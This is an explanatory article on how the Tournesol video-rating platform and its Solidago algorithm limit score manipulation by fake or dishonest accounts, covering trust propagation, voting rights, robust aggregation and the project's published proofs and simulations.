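# How Tournesol, the video-rating project Louis Faucon works on, protects its scores from manipulation

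## What Tournesol scores and who might try to manipulate it

Tournesol is an open-source website where volunteers judge which YouTube videos deserve a wide audience. Each contributor picks two videos and compares them. An algorithm combines the comparisons into one collective score per video, and the site recommends videos based on these scores. Viewers can see the results without an account, and a browser extension adds Tournesol's recommendations to the YouTube home page.

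Tournesol grew out of EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Lê Nguyên Hoang, an AI security researcher with a science channel on YouTube, had worried for years about recommendation algorithms and troll campaigns. As Hoang recounts in VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, a few friends spent a year building the platform in their spare time, then created a nonprofit, the Tournesol Association, in April 2021 to support it. Hoang is its president, according to Polytechnique Insights' profile *Lê Nguyên Hoang*. The founding white paper, *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021), sets a goal that extends beyond YouTube, which is to build a large, secure database of human judgments on what algorithms should recommend. Developers could also use it to train AI systems.

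Louis Faucon is the second of the white paper's sixteen authors. In 2019, according to AMLD's speaker profile *Louis Faucon*, he was a PhD student at EPFL working on learning analytics, the study of data about how people learn. He is also one of nine co-authors of the paper on the scoring system. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022) first described a four-step pipeline in *Tournesol*. They revised the paper in August 2023 and again in September 2024, when they renamed it *Solidago* after the six-step system that now computes the scores. The author lists place Faucon at the Tournesol Association. He is linked to the security design through these joint papers, so credit for it belongs to the group. Faucon did not co-write the paper behind one central component, the voting algorithm Mehestan, which Solidago adapts from *Robust Sparse Voting* by Allouah, Guerraoui, Hoang and Oscar Villemaud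 (2022).

By August 2023, Tournesol had collected over 137,000 comparisons of 27,000 videos from about 7,000 contributors, and processed them all on one modest four-core server. The September 2024 paper reports over 10,000 active users, 35,000 videos and 190,000 comparisons. Tournesol released version 3.8.2 of its Chrome extension in April 2025.

### From comparisons to one person's scores

Contributors compare two videos by moving a slider between −10 and 10. One end means the left video is far better, the other means the right one is, and 0 means they are about equal. The main question is which video "should be more largely recommended", and contributors answer as if they were the recommendation algorithm, with limited space for recommendations. They may also compare the videos on optional criteria such as reliability or clarity, which the system treats separately.

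Contributors choose whether to judge each video publicly or privately. A comparison enters the public dataset only if both videos in it are public. Private judgments protect people who could face retaliation, for example for favouring a video that criticises their employer or government. But outsiders cannot audit private judgments, which Hoang and colleagues acknowledge is a security drawback.

The slider positions are relative judgments, while a recommender needs a number for each video. The conversion relies on a generalized version of the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for deriving scores from pairwise contests. It assumes that the contributor has a hidden score for every video, and that the gap between two hidden scores makes some slider positions likelier than others. Let d be the score of video a minus the score of video b, and let r be the slider position divided by 10, with negative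 values favouring a. The model then gives r the probability density

p(r | d) = d · e^(−r·d) / (2 sinh d)

where the denominator, a hyperbolic sine, serves to make the probabilities add up to one. The larger d is, the more the density piles up at the end of the slider that favours a. The system then looks for the scores that best explain all of one contributor's comparisons, by minimising

0.01 · (sum of the squared scores) + sum over comparisons of [ln(sinh d / d) + r·d]

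The first term pulls every score towards zero and keeps it finite. If a contributor has made only one comparison, with the slider halfway towards video a, the formula gives a score of about 0.86 for a and −0.86 for b. With the slider at the very end, the scores are 5 and −5. Without the first term, the gap between the scores in the second case would be infinite.

Tournesol's first algorithm, in 2021, used the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which accepts only wins and losses. A slider left in the middle had the same effect as no comparison. Hoang and colleagues pointed out this flaw in the white paper. In the generalized model, a middle position draws the two videos' scores together. The model is also monotone, meaning that if a contributor changes some comparisons in favour of a video, that video's score in the contributor's own list cannot fall.

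This step needs no defence against attackers. Contributors control every comparison they enter, so tricking the formula would get them nothing they couldn't get by moving the slider. The result is each contributor's own list, which covers only the videos they compared. Manipulation becomes a problem when the system merges different people's lists.

Researchers close to the project want to use more kinds of data in this step. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that learns from both comparisons and direct ratings, such as likes. The model treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary video of neutral quality. In experiments on synthetic data, combining the two worked better than using either alone when the order of the very best items mattered most and the system chose which of them to compare. The model is a proposal for now, and Faucon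 did not co-write the paper.

### Fake accounts and real accounts

Anyone can open a Tournesol account, and some people have reasons to abuse that. A channel owner may want more viewers, and a political campaign may want a rival's videos to score lower. Allouah and colleagues cite Facebook's removal of 15 billion fake accounts within two years as a sign of how large the trade in fake activity has become.

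The easiest method is a Sybil attack, in which one person gains influence by running many accounts. For example, someone could open fifty accounts with free email addresses and have each one prefer the same video. If every account counted equally, that person would have fifty votes. To prevent this, Tournesol tries to determine whether a different person is behind each account, using email domains and contributors who vouch for one another.

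Identity checks don't stop a Byzantine contributor, a term from distributed computing for any participant who may send any input, including the most damaging one. For example, a hacker might steal the password of a professor with a verified university address. The account belongs to a real person and passes every check, but the hacker now controls its comparisons. A professor who lies on purpose, or who misreads the slider and enters everything backwards, also counts as Byzantine, because the defence does not depend on the contributor's motive.

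Real accounts can also act together. De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026), in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, studied this with data from Kuaishou, a large video-sharing platform. They looked at a recommender that filters out videos a user would probably mark "Not Interested". The platform uses a sample of past behaviour to set one filter threshold for all users, strict enough to keep the expected share of unwanted videos below a chosen limit. Genuine "Not Interested" clicks are rare, with an average rate of about 0.002% per user, so a few extra ones have a large effect. When a group starts flagging videos, the measured share of unwanted videos rises, the platform tightens the threshold, and good videos drop out of everyone's feed.

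In this way, a coordinated 1% of users could lower the quality of other people's recommendations by up to 20%, as measured by nDCG, a standard score for how close the most relevant items are to the top of a list. In the worst case, a group of 40 was enough, and its members flagged at most 1% of the videos they came across. They needed little or no knowledge of the algorithm. They could not bury a chosen category of videos, because the threshold does not depend on category. Setting a separate threshold for each user reduced the damage.

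Tournesol has no such filter, so the 20% figure does not transfer to it. Tournesol is more exposed in one respect, because users compare specific videos, and a group that wants to lower a particular video's score can rank it below others. Such groups are also cheap to assemble. De Toni and colleagues cite earlier research in which hiring 100 real users cost between $0.80 and $3.00. It is also not always clear whether a campaign is an attack, because fans who all vote for a video they admire look much like paid voters in the data.

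### Why little-rated videos are the hard case

Since the system cannot read motives, it limits what any contributor can do, honest or not. The property it aims for is Lipschitz resilience, which Allouah and colleagues define by comparing the result of a vote with the result after removing one voter. For a contributor with a given voting right, meaning a weight of at most 1 on a video's collective score, the condition is

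| score with the contributor − score without | ≤ L × voting right

where L is a constant that the designers choose. Tournesol's setting in 2023 was L = 0.1. A contributor with a full voting right can then move a video's score by at most 0.1, and one with a voting right of 0.3 by at most 0.03. Ten colluders with full rights can move it by at most 1. (These are internal units, before the system converts scores for display.)

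More familiar safeguards, such as the median, rely on honest people outnumbering attackers. If three honest contributors give a video 1, 2 and 3, and an attacker gives it 1,000, the average jumps from 2 to 251.5, while the median rises only from 2 to 2.5. But if no honest contributor has scored the video, the attacker's 1,000 is both the average and the median. Allouah and colleagues prove that neither the average nor the median is Lipschitz resilient.

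This situation is common on Tournesol because voting is sparse, as nobody can watch more than a small fraction of the videos. Based on the 2024 figures, the average video appears in about eleven comparisons, and several of those may come from one person. In the white paper's early data, a few contributors supplied most of the ratings. Hoang told VentureBeat in 2022 that the lack of data was "by far" the main limitation. Even if nearly all of Tournesol's contributors are honest, an attacker can pick a video that none of them has rated and become its only rater.

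In 2021 Hoang and colleagues defined Byzantine resilience as protection against a minority of misbehaving contributors, and added that no algorithmic trick can protect against a majority of malicious data sources. Lipschitz resilience doesn't remove that limit, because a large enough group can still move a score wherever it likes, but the group needs more voting rights to move the score further. The same rule applies to sincere contributors, so an expert who is the first to rate an excellent lecture can raise its score by at most 0.1.

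Sparse voting causes a second problem, even when everyone is honest. Some contributors use the whole slider, others stay near the middle, and some compare only videos they already admire. A score of 2 from one contributor may therefore mean something quite different from a 2 from another, and the system has to correct for this before combining their scores.

Solidago, which has run on Tournesol since September 2023, divides the work into six steps:

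1. It computes a trust score for each account from the account's email domain and from the vouches of other contributors.
2. It turns trust scores into voting rights, separately for each account on each video.
3. It derives each contributor's own scores from that contributor's comparisons, with the generalized Bradley-Terry model.
4. It puts the scores of all contributors on a common scale, with an adapted version of Mehestan.
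5. It combines the scaled scores into a collective score for each video, while limiting how far any one contributor can move the result.
6. It converts the collective scores into numbers between −100 and 100, which the site displays.

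## Deciding how much weight each account gets

The first two of Solidago's six steps determine how much weight each account gets. Tournesol would ideally give each person one vote, but it can only assign votes to accounts, and one person can quickly open dozens of them.

Cryptocurrencies face the same difficulty, since anyone may join those too, and they usually solve it by tying influence to something scarce. Proof of work uses computing power, proof of space uses storage, and proof of stake uses the participant's holdings of the currency. An attacker then gains nothing by splitting into fifty accounts, because all fifty share the same resources. In the 2023 version of their paper, Hoang and colleagues reject all three methods for Tournesol. They consider them unfair because they favour richer people and people with access to cheaper resources. A very rich attacker, such as a state or a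 large company that wanted to steer recommendations, could also still buy control.

Proof of personhood fits better in principle, because each human gets exactly one credential, whatever their wealth. But enforcing that limit requires checking every newcomer against everyone already enrolled. Requiring official documents excludes people who have none and forces everyone else to reveal who they are. Biometric scans need equipment and a sensitive database, and if a credential depends on owning a phone, someone with ten phones gets ten votes. In the 2021 white paper, Hoang and colleagues concluded that no reliable method yet worked at scale. Tournesol instead uses an approximation that combines email addresses with vouching by other contributors.

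### Trusted email domains

Tournesol asks people who open an account to validate an email address, if possible one from a trusted domain. A domain is trusted if it seems unlikely enough that anyone could create a large number of fake accounts there. Examples include EPFL's @epfl.ch, the World Health Organization's @who.int and Reporters Without Borders' @rsf.org. These organisations give addresses to staff, students or members they know, so in effect they vouch for them. Tournesol doesn't trust @gmail.com or @proton.me, because anyone can get an address there, or personal domains, because the owner can create as many addresses as they like.

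An account with a validated email address at a trusted domain is "pretrusted" and starts with a trust score of 0.8. All other accounts start at zero.

Tournesol's managers keep the list of domains by hand and publish it, so outsiders can inspect it and object to an entry. This still leaves a few people with a good deal of power in a system otherwise meant to be collaborative. Hoang and colleagues name collective control of the list as future work.

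The test concerns bulk creation, so it lets small abuses through. For example, a researcher with posts at two universities could open two pretrusted accounts. More seriously, an attacker could break into a trusted organisation's email system and create hundreds of addresses there, a risk the white paper had already raised in 2021. But Hoang and colleagues thought another drawback was perhaps more important: the rule shuts out most potential contributors, who have no address at a university or international body.

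In 2021, only verified contributors affected the collective scores, while other contributors received only personal recommendations. A verified contributor's influence on a video's score grew with the number of times they had compared that video. Three comparisons gave them half of the maximum influence, and nine gave them 75%.

### Vouching and the sink

Vouching is meant to let everyone else gain trust. A contributor who vouches for another account states that it belongs to a human being who has no other active account on Tournesol. The second part is hard to know for certain, even about a friend. Hoang and colleagues have considered adding other kinds of vouching, such as for a person's degrees or expertise, but the trust calculation uses only this one.

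In the first design, from 2021, each email-verified account had a certain amount of vouching power, and an account became certified once it had received enough. The white paper left open which algorithm could do this securely. Instead of using a threshold, the later system gives every account a trust score between 0 and 1, which depends on who vouched for it and how many others those people vouched for.

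If a contributor has vouched for k accounts, each of these vouches has the weight

1 / (k + 5)

The 5 stands for an imaginary account called the "sink". Every contributor automatically vouches for the sink, which counts as five vouchees. Trust that flows to it disappears, so a contributor with one vouchee passes on a sixth of the trust they could give.

Without the sink, a contributor's first vouchee would get everything and a second vouch would halve that person's share, so anyone who had vouched for a close friend would hesitate before vouching for a colleague. With the sink, a second vouch reduces the first person's share only from 1/6 to 1/7, a loss of 14%, while the total the contributor hands out grows by 71%. The weights of k vouches add up to k/(k + 5), which is always below 1, so even somebody who vouches for a thousand accounts cannot pass on more than their own trust allows.

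### How LipschiTrust spreads trust

The algorithm that turns vouches into scores is LipschiTrust, which Hoang and colleagues developed for Tournesol. For every account it requires that

trust = min( pretrust + 0.8 × incoming vouches, 1 )

where "incoming vouches" means the sum, over everyone who vouched for the account, of the voucher's trust times the weight of the vouch. The factor 0.8 is the decay, usually written β, so trust shrinks by at least a fifth with each link it travels along. The minimum caps every score at 1.

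Because each account's score depends on other accounts' scores, the system computes them in rounds. It starts with the pretrust values and applies the formula to all accounts repeatedly, using the results of each round in the next. Every round cuts the remaining error by at least a fifth, and the scores converge to a single solution. For 10,000 accounts, 124 rounds are enough to bring the total error below Tournesol's tolerance of one hundred-millionth.

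Suppose a professor with a pretrusted account and a trust score of 0.8 vouches for one friend, who has a Gmail address and no other vouches. The friend's trust is 0.8 × 0.8/6, or about 0.107. If the friend then vouches for one sister, she gets 0.8 × 0.107/6, about 0.014. If the professor vouches for more people directly, the numbers develop as follows:

| People the professor vouches for | Trust each one receives | Total handed out |
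|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.183 |
| 5 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| 20 | 0.026 | 0.512 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.610 |

The total approaches 0.64 but never reaches it. The professor's own score doesn't fall as a result of vouching.

LipschiTrust adapts EigenTrust, an algorithm that Kamvar and colleagues published in 2003 and that others have applied to file sharing and message routing. EigenTrust resembles Google's PageRank. It can be pictured as a walker who starts at a random pretrusted account and follows vouches at random, occasionally jumping back to the start. The more often the walker visits an account, the more trust that account has. The walker can visit one popular account very often, and that account then passes a great deal of trust to whomever it vouches for. Hoang and colleagues could not use EigenTrust or its many variants unchanged, because none guarantees a limit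 on a single participant's effect.

Capping each account's trust at 1 limits how much trust it can create in other accounts. If 100 pretrusted contributors each vouched for the same well-known YouTuber and for nobody else, the incoming trust would add up to about 10.7. Without the cap, the YouTuber, or a hacker who stole the YouTuber's password, could then use vouches to create up to 42.7 units of trust in other accounts. The cap reduces that maximum to 4 units.

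That figure comes from the main theorem about LipschiTrust. Take all the trust scores on the platform, delete one contributor's vouches, and compute the scores again. The changes, added up over all accounts, come to at most

β / (1 − β) × the contributor's trust

where the last factor is the trust the contributor has without their own vouches. With β = 0.8 the fraction equals 4, so the professor with a trust of 0.8 can add at most 3.2 to everyone else's scores together. The proof is short. In the first round after the professor's vouches appear, they add at most 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because the weights of the vouches sum to less than 1. In the next round the recipients pass on at most 0.8 of that, then 0.8 of the remainder, and so on. The series 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.41 + … adds up to 3.2, and the cap can only make the sum smaller.

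A dishonest professor can come close to this ceiling by opening fake accounts that all vouch for one another. With six such accounts, of which the professor vouches for five, the fakes have a combined trust of 0.53. With 101 accounts, of which the professor vouches for 100, they have 2.56, and with ten times as many they have 3.12. The sink therefore makes the attack more work but doesn't lower its ceiling. Since email addresses cost next to nothing, one determined cheat can realistically obtain 3.2 in addition to the 0.8 of their own account.

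An account has a positive trust score only if a chain of vouches leads to it from a pretrusted account. Someone without a pretrusted accomplice therefore can't gain trust by creating ten thousand fake accounts that vouch for each other. The fakes all start at zero, and each round only multiplies those zeros, so their scores stay at zero.

The starting value, pretrust, differs between published versions of the system. It is 1 in the main text of the September 2024 paper by Hoang and colleagues, but 0.8 in that paper's appendix and in the 2023 version. *Trust propagation*, Tournesol's documentation of the public code, also lists a default of 0.8, along with a decay of 0.8 and a sink of 5. A live server can override a default, but 0.8 is the more likely value. If pretrust were 1, the one person the professor vouches for would get 0.133, and the ceiling would rise from 3.2 to 4. Pretrusted contributors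 would also gain nothing from vouches, because they would start at the cap. With a pretrust of 0.8, two colleagues who each vouch only for the professor would raise the professor to 1.

### Voting rights on each video

If trust scores served directly as voting rights, anyone without a trusted address or a well-connected friend would have no say at all. Solidago's second step softens this. Every account that rates a video gets a voting right above zero on it, but accounts with little trust have to share a limited budget of extra weight, which the papers call "overtrust". For each video,

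budget = 2 + 0.1 × trusted weight

where the trusted weight is the sum of the raters' trust scores. The system then looks for a minimum voting right, the same for all raters of that video, and lifts everyone below the minimum up to it. It chooses the minimum so that all these top-ups together use up exactly the budget. If the budget is large enough to lift everyone to 1, the minimum is 1. Accounts whose trust already exceeds the minimum keep their trust score as their voting right.

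Suppose five pretrusted contributors, each with a trust of 0.8, have publicly rated a video. The trusted weight is 4 and the budget is 2.4. If 100 accounts with zero trust rate the same video, each gets a voting right of 0.024. If 10,000 do, each gets 0.00024. The total is 2.4 in both cases, so past a certain point, extra fake accounts don't help an attacker. The professor's friend, with a trust of 0.107, has more than four times the weight of an unverified account in the first case and over 400 times in the second.

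Unverified accounts get much more weight on videos with few raters. The first two people to rate a video each get a full voting right of 1, whether or not they are verified. If a video has only three raters, all unverified, each gets two thirds. An attacker who targets obscure videos needs only two accounts to claim the whole budget. The damage stays small because each unit of voting right can move a score only by a limited amount. Hoang and colleagues calculate that a total weight of 2 can raise a video's displayed score to 19.6 at most, just under the site's recommendation threshold of 20, so unverified accounts alone can never push a video past it. The number 2 therefore looks like a deliberate choice.

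But if one accomplice is a pretrusted rater, that rater adds 0.8 to the total and raises the budget to 2.08. The total is then 2.88, and the same calculation allows a displayed score of up to 27.7.

For popular videos, the budget settles at a tenth of the trusted weight, so unverified accounts hold about an eleventh of all voting rights and have little influence. But they hold 37.5% in the example with five pretrusted raters, and they can outweigh the trusted raters when the trusted weight is below about 2.2, as it is when a video has only one or two pretrusted raters and no vouched ones. Tournesol's videos average about eleven comparisons each, so many probably fall in this range.

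Private ratings count half as much as public ones. A pretrusted contributor who rates a video privately has a voting right of 0.4 instead of 0.8, and adds only 0.4 to the trusted weight. Private ratings are penalized because they lack outside audits, but the penalty reduces the influence of the people whom private rating is meant to protect. It also does little against a large group of fake accounts. If all 100 unverified accounts in the example rated privately, each would use half as much of the budget, so the minimum voting right would double, and after the penalty each account would again have 0.024. If only 50 rated privately, they would have 0.016 each and the other 50 would have 0.032 each.

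### Inclusion against security

The budget is a compromise, and both of its numbers are matters of judgment. A larger budget would give newcomers more influence but would also make it easier for attackers to manipulate scores. A budget of zero would restore the 2021 rule, under which unverified people had no influence. Experiments alone cannot determine the right value, because it depends on how much exclusion is acceptable for a given gain in safety.

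An attack also reduces the influence of honest unverified contributors. If 100 of them rate the video in the example, they share 2.4 units of voting right. If an attacker then adds 10,000 fake accounts, the 100 honest contributors together keep only 0.024 units. The fake accounts can't exceed the budget, but they take nearly all of it from the honest contributors who relied on it.

An honest newcomer's only lasting remedy is a vouch, and people tend to vouch for their friends. Since trust starts at universities and international organisations, it reaches the friends of academics first. In the white paper, Hoang and colleagues expected the community to have too many young, technology-savvy men in any case. They were considering extra voting rights for people from underrepresented groups, and for experts on technical subjects. The formulas above include neither idea.

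Vouching also relies on pretrusted people being careful, but the formula gives them little reason to be. A contributor who vouches for a fake account loses no trust when the fake is discovered. Contributors could also sell vouches. A pretrusted seller with 20 customers gives each a trust of 0.026, barely more than the 0.024 that an unverified account gets without a vouch when 100 such accounts rate a video. But if 10,000 fake accounts rate the video, the buyer's 0.026 is about a hundred times what an unverified account gets. The vouch also applies to every video the buyer rates.

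LipschiTrust's theorem limits how much trust each seller can create, but the total grows with the number of sellers. Ten corrupt pretrusted contributors can create up to 32 units of trust among fake accounts, compared with a trusted weight of 4 on a video with five honest pretrusted raters. No property of the network prevents this, so the protection depends on such people being rare and expensive to recruit.

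A break-in at a trusted domain would be worse, because the attacker would need no accomplices. A hundred invented addresses would bring 80 units of trust, and up to 400 if enough fake accounts further down the chain vouched for each other. Tournesol's managers could undo this by removing the domain from the trusted list. The next calculation would set its accounts' pretrust to zero, and every account that depended on them alone would lose its trust as well. The domain's honest users would also lose their trust, unless someone outside the domain had vouched for them.

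## Combining scores so that no contributor can move them far

After the system sets the voting rights and computes each contributor's scores, it combines those scores into one collective score per video.

A single extreme vote can move the average by any amount, but it has little effect on the median as long as most raters roughly agree. When opinion is divided, though, one vote can still decide the median. Suppose 1,000 contributors give a video 0 and another 1,000 give it 5. Every number from 0 to 5 is then a median, and Allouah and colleagues pick the one closest to zero, so the score is 0. If one more contributor votes 5, the score jumps to 5. Allouah and colleagues use a tie like this to prove that the median isn't Lipschitz resilient, however many people vote.

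### The quadratically regularized median

The ordinary median is the number with the smallest total distance to all the votes. The quadratically regularized median adds a penalty for moving away from zero. It is the number z that minimises

z² / (2L) + sum over contributors of [voting right × |z − vote|]

Each vote above z pulls the result up and each vote below pulls it down. The strength of the pull equals the contributor's voting right, no matter how far away the vote is. The penalty pulls z back towards zero, more strongly the further z has moved. Unless the result coincides with one of the votes, these forces balance at

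z = L × (voting rights above z − voting rights below z)

With L = 0.1 and full voting rights, one vote of 5 gives a score of 0.1, ten such votes give 1, and fifty or more give 5. A single vote of 1,000 also gives only 0.1. In the example with divided opinion, the extra vote moves the score from 0 to 0.1 instead of to 5.

This median is Lipschitz resilient because the penalty makes the slope of the formula rise by at least 1/L for each unit that z increases. A contributor with voting right w changes the slope by at most w. The minimum lies where the slope is zero, so the contributor can move it by at most L × w. If L is very large, the penalty vanishes and the result is the ordinary median.

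The same limit holds back honest contributors: thirty sincere votes of 5, with nobody disagreeing, give a video only a 3.

### Harsh and generous raters

The regularized median only works if contributors' scores are on a common scale. Consider four videos, A to D, with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. A harsh rater who has seen only A, B and C gives them −3, −2 and 0. A generous rater who has seen only B, C and D gives them 0, 4 and 6. The two agree completely about the videos but score them on different scales.

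Mehestan, which Allouah and colleagues presented at the AISTATS conference on AI and statistics in 2024, corrects for this in four steps:

1. It normalises each contributor's list so that the lowest score is 0 and the highest is 1. The harsh rater's scores for A, B and C become 0, 1/3 and 1. The generous rater's scores for B, C and D become 0, 2/3 and 1.
2. It finds a scaling factor for each contributor by comparing the gaps between videos that two people have both rated. The gap between B and C is 2/3 in both lists, so neither needs stretching. Someone who had rated only B and C would have normalised scores of 0 and 1, and the comparison with the other two would suggest shrinking that list by a third.
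3. It finds a shift for each contributor. The generous rater's normalised scores for B and C are both 1/3 lower than the harsh rater's. If there are equal numbers of both kinds of rater, the harsh lists move down by 1/6 and the generous ones move up by 1/6.
4. It combines the adjusted scores for each video with the quadratically regularized median.

After the third step, both raters give B a score of 1/6 and C a score of 5/6, while A has −1/6 and D has 7/6. The gaps are 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, in the same proportions as the true gaps of 1, 2 and 1.

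Normalising alone would not have been enough. If the system had taken the median straight after the first step, A and B would both have scored 0, although everyone who rated both prefers B. Allouah and colleagues state in their presentation slides that no way of normalising each list on its own makes the median recover shared preferences from sparse votes, so contributors' scales have to depend on one another.

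This dependence also lets a dishonest contributor try to distort other people's scales. Mehestan therefore finds the regularized median of the suggested scaling factors and shifts, pulls in any suggestion that lies too far from it, and then takes the average. The permitted distance grows with the number of voters. For suggestions between −1 and 1 and a limit of L = 0.1 on one contributor's effect, the result equals the plain average once 80 people vote. Mehestan uses a limit of L/7 for each of its three combining operations so that one contributor's combined effect stays within L.

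### What Mehestan guarantees, and at what price

Allouah and colleagues prove two properties of Mehestan. It is Lipschitz resilient as a whole, so the limit on each voter's influence holds even if attackers target the scales as well as the final vote. It also has "sparse unanimity", which means that it recovers the preferences of voters who all agree, up to a common scale, even if each has rated only some of the items. This holds if any two voters have at least two items in common that both scored differently, and if each item has more than

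(8 / L) × (largest gap / smallest gap)²

raters. The gaps are the differences between the true scores of two items, leaving out exact ties. For true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2 and L = 0.1, the number is 80 × 4², or 1,280 raters per item. If the best item's true score were 1.1 instead of 2, the smallest gap would shrink to 0.1 and the number would rise to 76,880, several times the number of active users that Tournesol reported in 2024. These numbers are sufficient, and fewer raters may do in practice. Halving L makes each attacker half as powerful but doubles the number. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this trade-off.

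The unanimity condition is also strict, because the theorem doesn't apply if even one voter, honest or not, has different preferences. The slides describe a more ambitious goal of recovering the preferences of an honest majority. But in the paper, Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no Lipschitz resilient algorithm can guarantee this when votes are sparse. An attacker's influence is still limited, but nobody has proved that the result is correct when attackers are present.

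Allouah and colleagues also tested the algorithm on artificial data, with 150 voters and 300 items. They drew a true score for each item at random and gave each honest voter a stretched and shifted copy of these scores. Each voter reported only a random selection of their scores. To imitate people who choose what they rate, they deleted the scores that half of the voters gave to the best 20% of items, and the scores that the other half gave to the worst 20%. They measured how closely each method's results correlated with the true scores, and averaged over 20 random runs.

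Experiments compared four methods: the plain median, the median after normalising each list, Mehestan with L = 0.1, and Mehestan with no limit on influence. The plain median failed throughout. When voters rated enough items, Mehestan recovered the true scores well, while the median of normalised lists did not. But when ratings were sparsest, Mehestan did worse than the median of normalised lists, probably because too few voters had rated the same items for it to find their scales. This weakness matters for Tournesol because most people there rate few videos.

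In a second test, the researchers added malicious voters who rated every item, all submitting the same random scores. Honest voters rated only about 8% of the items, so even if only a tenth of voters were malicious, they would supply most of the scores. Mehestan with L = 0.1 resisted the attack much better than the version without a limit, which let the attackers distort everyone's scale. Without attackers, the limit reduced accuracy only slightly. The test did not include an attacker who studies the algorithm and targets one item.

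### How Tournesol adapted it

Mehestan's recovery guarantee needs most voters to be sufficiently active, which Hoang and colleagues note is "far from being the case" on Tournesol. The original algorithm is also slow, because it compares every pair of contributors on every pair of videos they share.

Solidago uses a small group of contributors to set the scale. It selects up to 100 contributors with a trust score of at least 0.1, choosing those who have compared the most videos. It first adjusts their scales to one another, then fits everyone else's scales to theirs. It skips the initial normalisation because the Bradley-Terry model already produces scores on a roughly meaningful scale.

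In the 2023 version, Hoang and colleagues favoured accuracy over security when they scaled the scores of this group, because they had few active contributors and considered scaling less critical than the final vote. But the entry requirement is low. The professor's friend from the earlier example, with a trust of 0.107, would qualify by comparing enough videos. An attacker who broke into a trusted email domain could create a hundred accounts with a trust of 0.8, make them more active than the honest contributors, and take over most or all of the places in the group.

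Solidago also tracks how uncertain each score is. In the regularized median, it replaces the distance |z − vote| with

√( uncertainty² + (z − vote)² )

so that an uncertain vote pulls less strongly when it is close to the result. For example, the score of 0.86 that results from a single comparison with the slider halfway has an uncertainty of about 2.2 under the 2023 formula. If the contributor is the only rater and has a full voting right, and if scaling leaves these numbers unchanged, the collective score is about 0.035 instead of 0.1. More comparisons would reduce the uncertainty and bring the contributor closer to full influence.

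Tournesol also adjusts scores across the whole platform in two ways. Many scaled scores are extreme, some more than 30 standard deviations from the mean, so the system divides all scores by a deviation large enough to cover 90% of them. It then shifts the scale so that about 15% of the scores fall below zero. Contributors mostly rate good videos, so without this shift, a video that nobody has rated would look as good as an average rated one.

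Contributors influence only the scores of videos they have compared. The system could guess how they would rate other videos, based on people with similar taste, as commercial recommenders do, but then a liar could affect the scores of videos they never rated. EPFL's *Robust Collaborative Filtering*, a student research project, aims to develop a guessing method that provably limits each user's influence on the others.

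### Favouring consensus

In 2023, Tournesol used the regularized median to combine the adjusted scores. It now uses a regularized 20% quantile. In a large vote, about 80% of the voting rights lie above this quantile, so a video that nearly everyone considers good scores higher than one that half of the contributors love and half detest.

Tournesol's developers tested how the choice of quantile affected the ranking of 484 videos, each with at least 100 comparisons from at least 10 contributors. They varied the quantile from 10% to 80% and almost removed the limit on individual influence, so that only the choice of quantile mattered. The videos that lost the most places were political or dealt with divisive topics such as eating meat.

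To produce a 20% quantile, votes below the result must pull four times as hard as votes above it. The formula that the developers published in 2024 has these strengths the wrong way round, so taken literally it gives the 80% quantile, which would favour divisive videos. This is probably a misprint, because the developers assume the 20% quantile in both their explanation and the accompanying proof, and the formula that Hoang and colleagues gave in 2023 for other quantiles in the system has the strengths the right way round. Only checking the code running on the server could confirm this. The newer formula restores the limit of L on how far one contributor can move the result, whereas the older one allowed up to 1.6 × L at the 20% quantile.

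Using the 20% quantile instead of the regularized median to favour consensus also affects security, because it makes a video's score harder to raise and easier to lower. Suppose 80 contributors with full voting rights give a video a 2, and 20 attackers give it −5. With the regularized median, the score stays at 2, because the supporters far outnumber the attackers. With the 20% quantile, each supporter has only a quarter of an attacker's influence, so the two groups cancel out and the score falls to 0. The score displayed on the site would drop from 89 to 0. The attack stays within the limit set by Lipschitz resilience, since 20 attackers can move the score by at most 20 × 0.1 = 2, but it succeeds with a fifth of the votes.

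### The recommendation threshold

The last step converts each collective score x into a displayed number with the formula

100 · x / √(1 + x²)

With L = 0.1, a group with a total voting right of 2 can raise x to at most 0.2, which this formula converts to the maximum score of 19.6. A video therefore needs at least three contributors to reach the recommendation threshold of 20.

The requirement is much stricter with the 20% quantile in its intended direction. Each supporter with a full voting right adds 0.025, so two would bring the displayed score to about 5, and it would take nine to pass 20. That is a lot to require of honest contributors who discover a good but obscure video.

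The developers chose L = 0.1 by comparing how different values spread the scores. With 0.05, they feared that only videos with very many raters could earn a noteworthy score. With 0.2, three contributors could lift a video above 40. That result fits the earlier median, since with the intended 20% quantile three supporters could lift a video only to about 15.

The 19.6 figure limits only what contributors can do directly in the final vote. A member of the group that sets the scale can also influence how the system adjusts other people's scores. A change in the platform-wide shift moves every rated video at once. Contributors can also raise accomplices' voting rights by vouching for them. Each operation may have its own limit, but an attacker can manipulate several at once.

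### Testing the whole system

The developers also simulated all six steps together, with 30 users and 50 items. Honest users had similar but not identical tastes. Dishonest users held the opposite of the typical honest preferences and vouched for one another. The developers varied the share of honest users from 1% to 100%, tried values of 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3 for L in the final vote, and repeated each setting 100 times. They measured the correlation between the collective scores and the true ones.

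With a small L, the correlation stayed positive even when most users were dishonest. The developers credit this to pretrust and vouching as well as to the limit on influence. (They wrote "trustworthy" rather than "dishonest", which seems to be a slip, because a positive correlation would be unremarkable if most users were honest.) When most users were honest, a larger L gave more accurate results. A platform that expects few attackers can therefore gain accuracy by raising L, but attackers will do more damage if it has underestimated their number.

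In another simulation, with 100 items, users mainly compared videos they already liked. This made the collective scores less accurate, especially when the limit on influence in the scaling step was so strict that the system barely adjusted anyone's scale, leaving honest differences between raters uncorrected.

Both simulations assumed that every pretrusted user was honest, so they left out stolen university accounts, corrupt professors and break-ins at trusted domains, the cases in which an attacker starts with the most trust. With only 30 users, they also could not show what happens when thousands of fake accounts compete for the same small budget of voting rights. According to the published settings, the final vote used the regularized median, so the simulations did not test the 20% quantile. Anyone can rerun them with Tournesol's public software package, *Solidago*, and change the settings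 in a text file.

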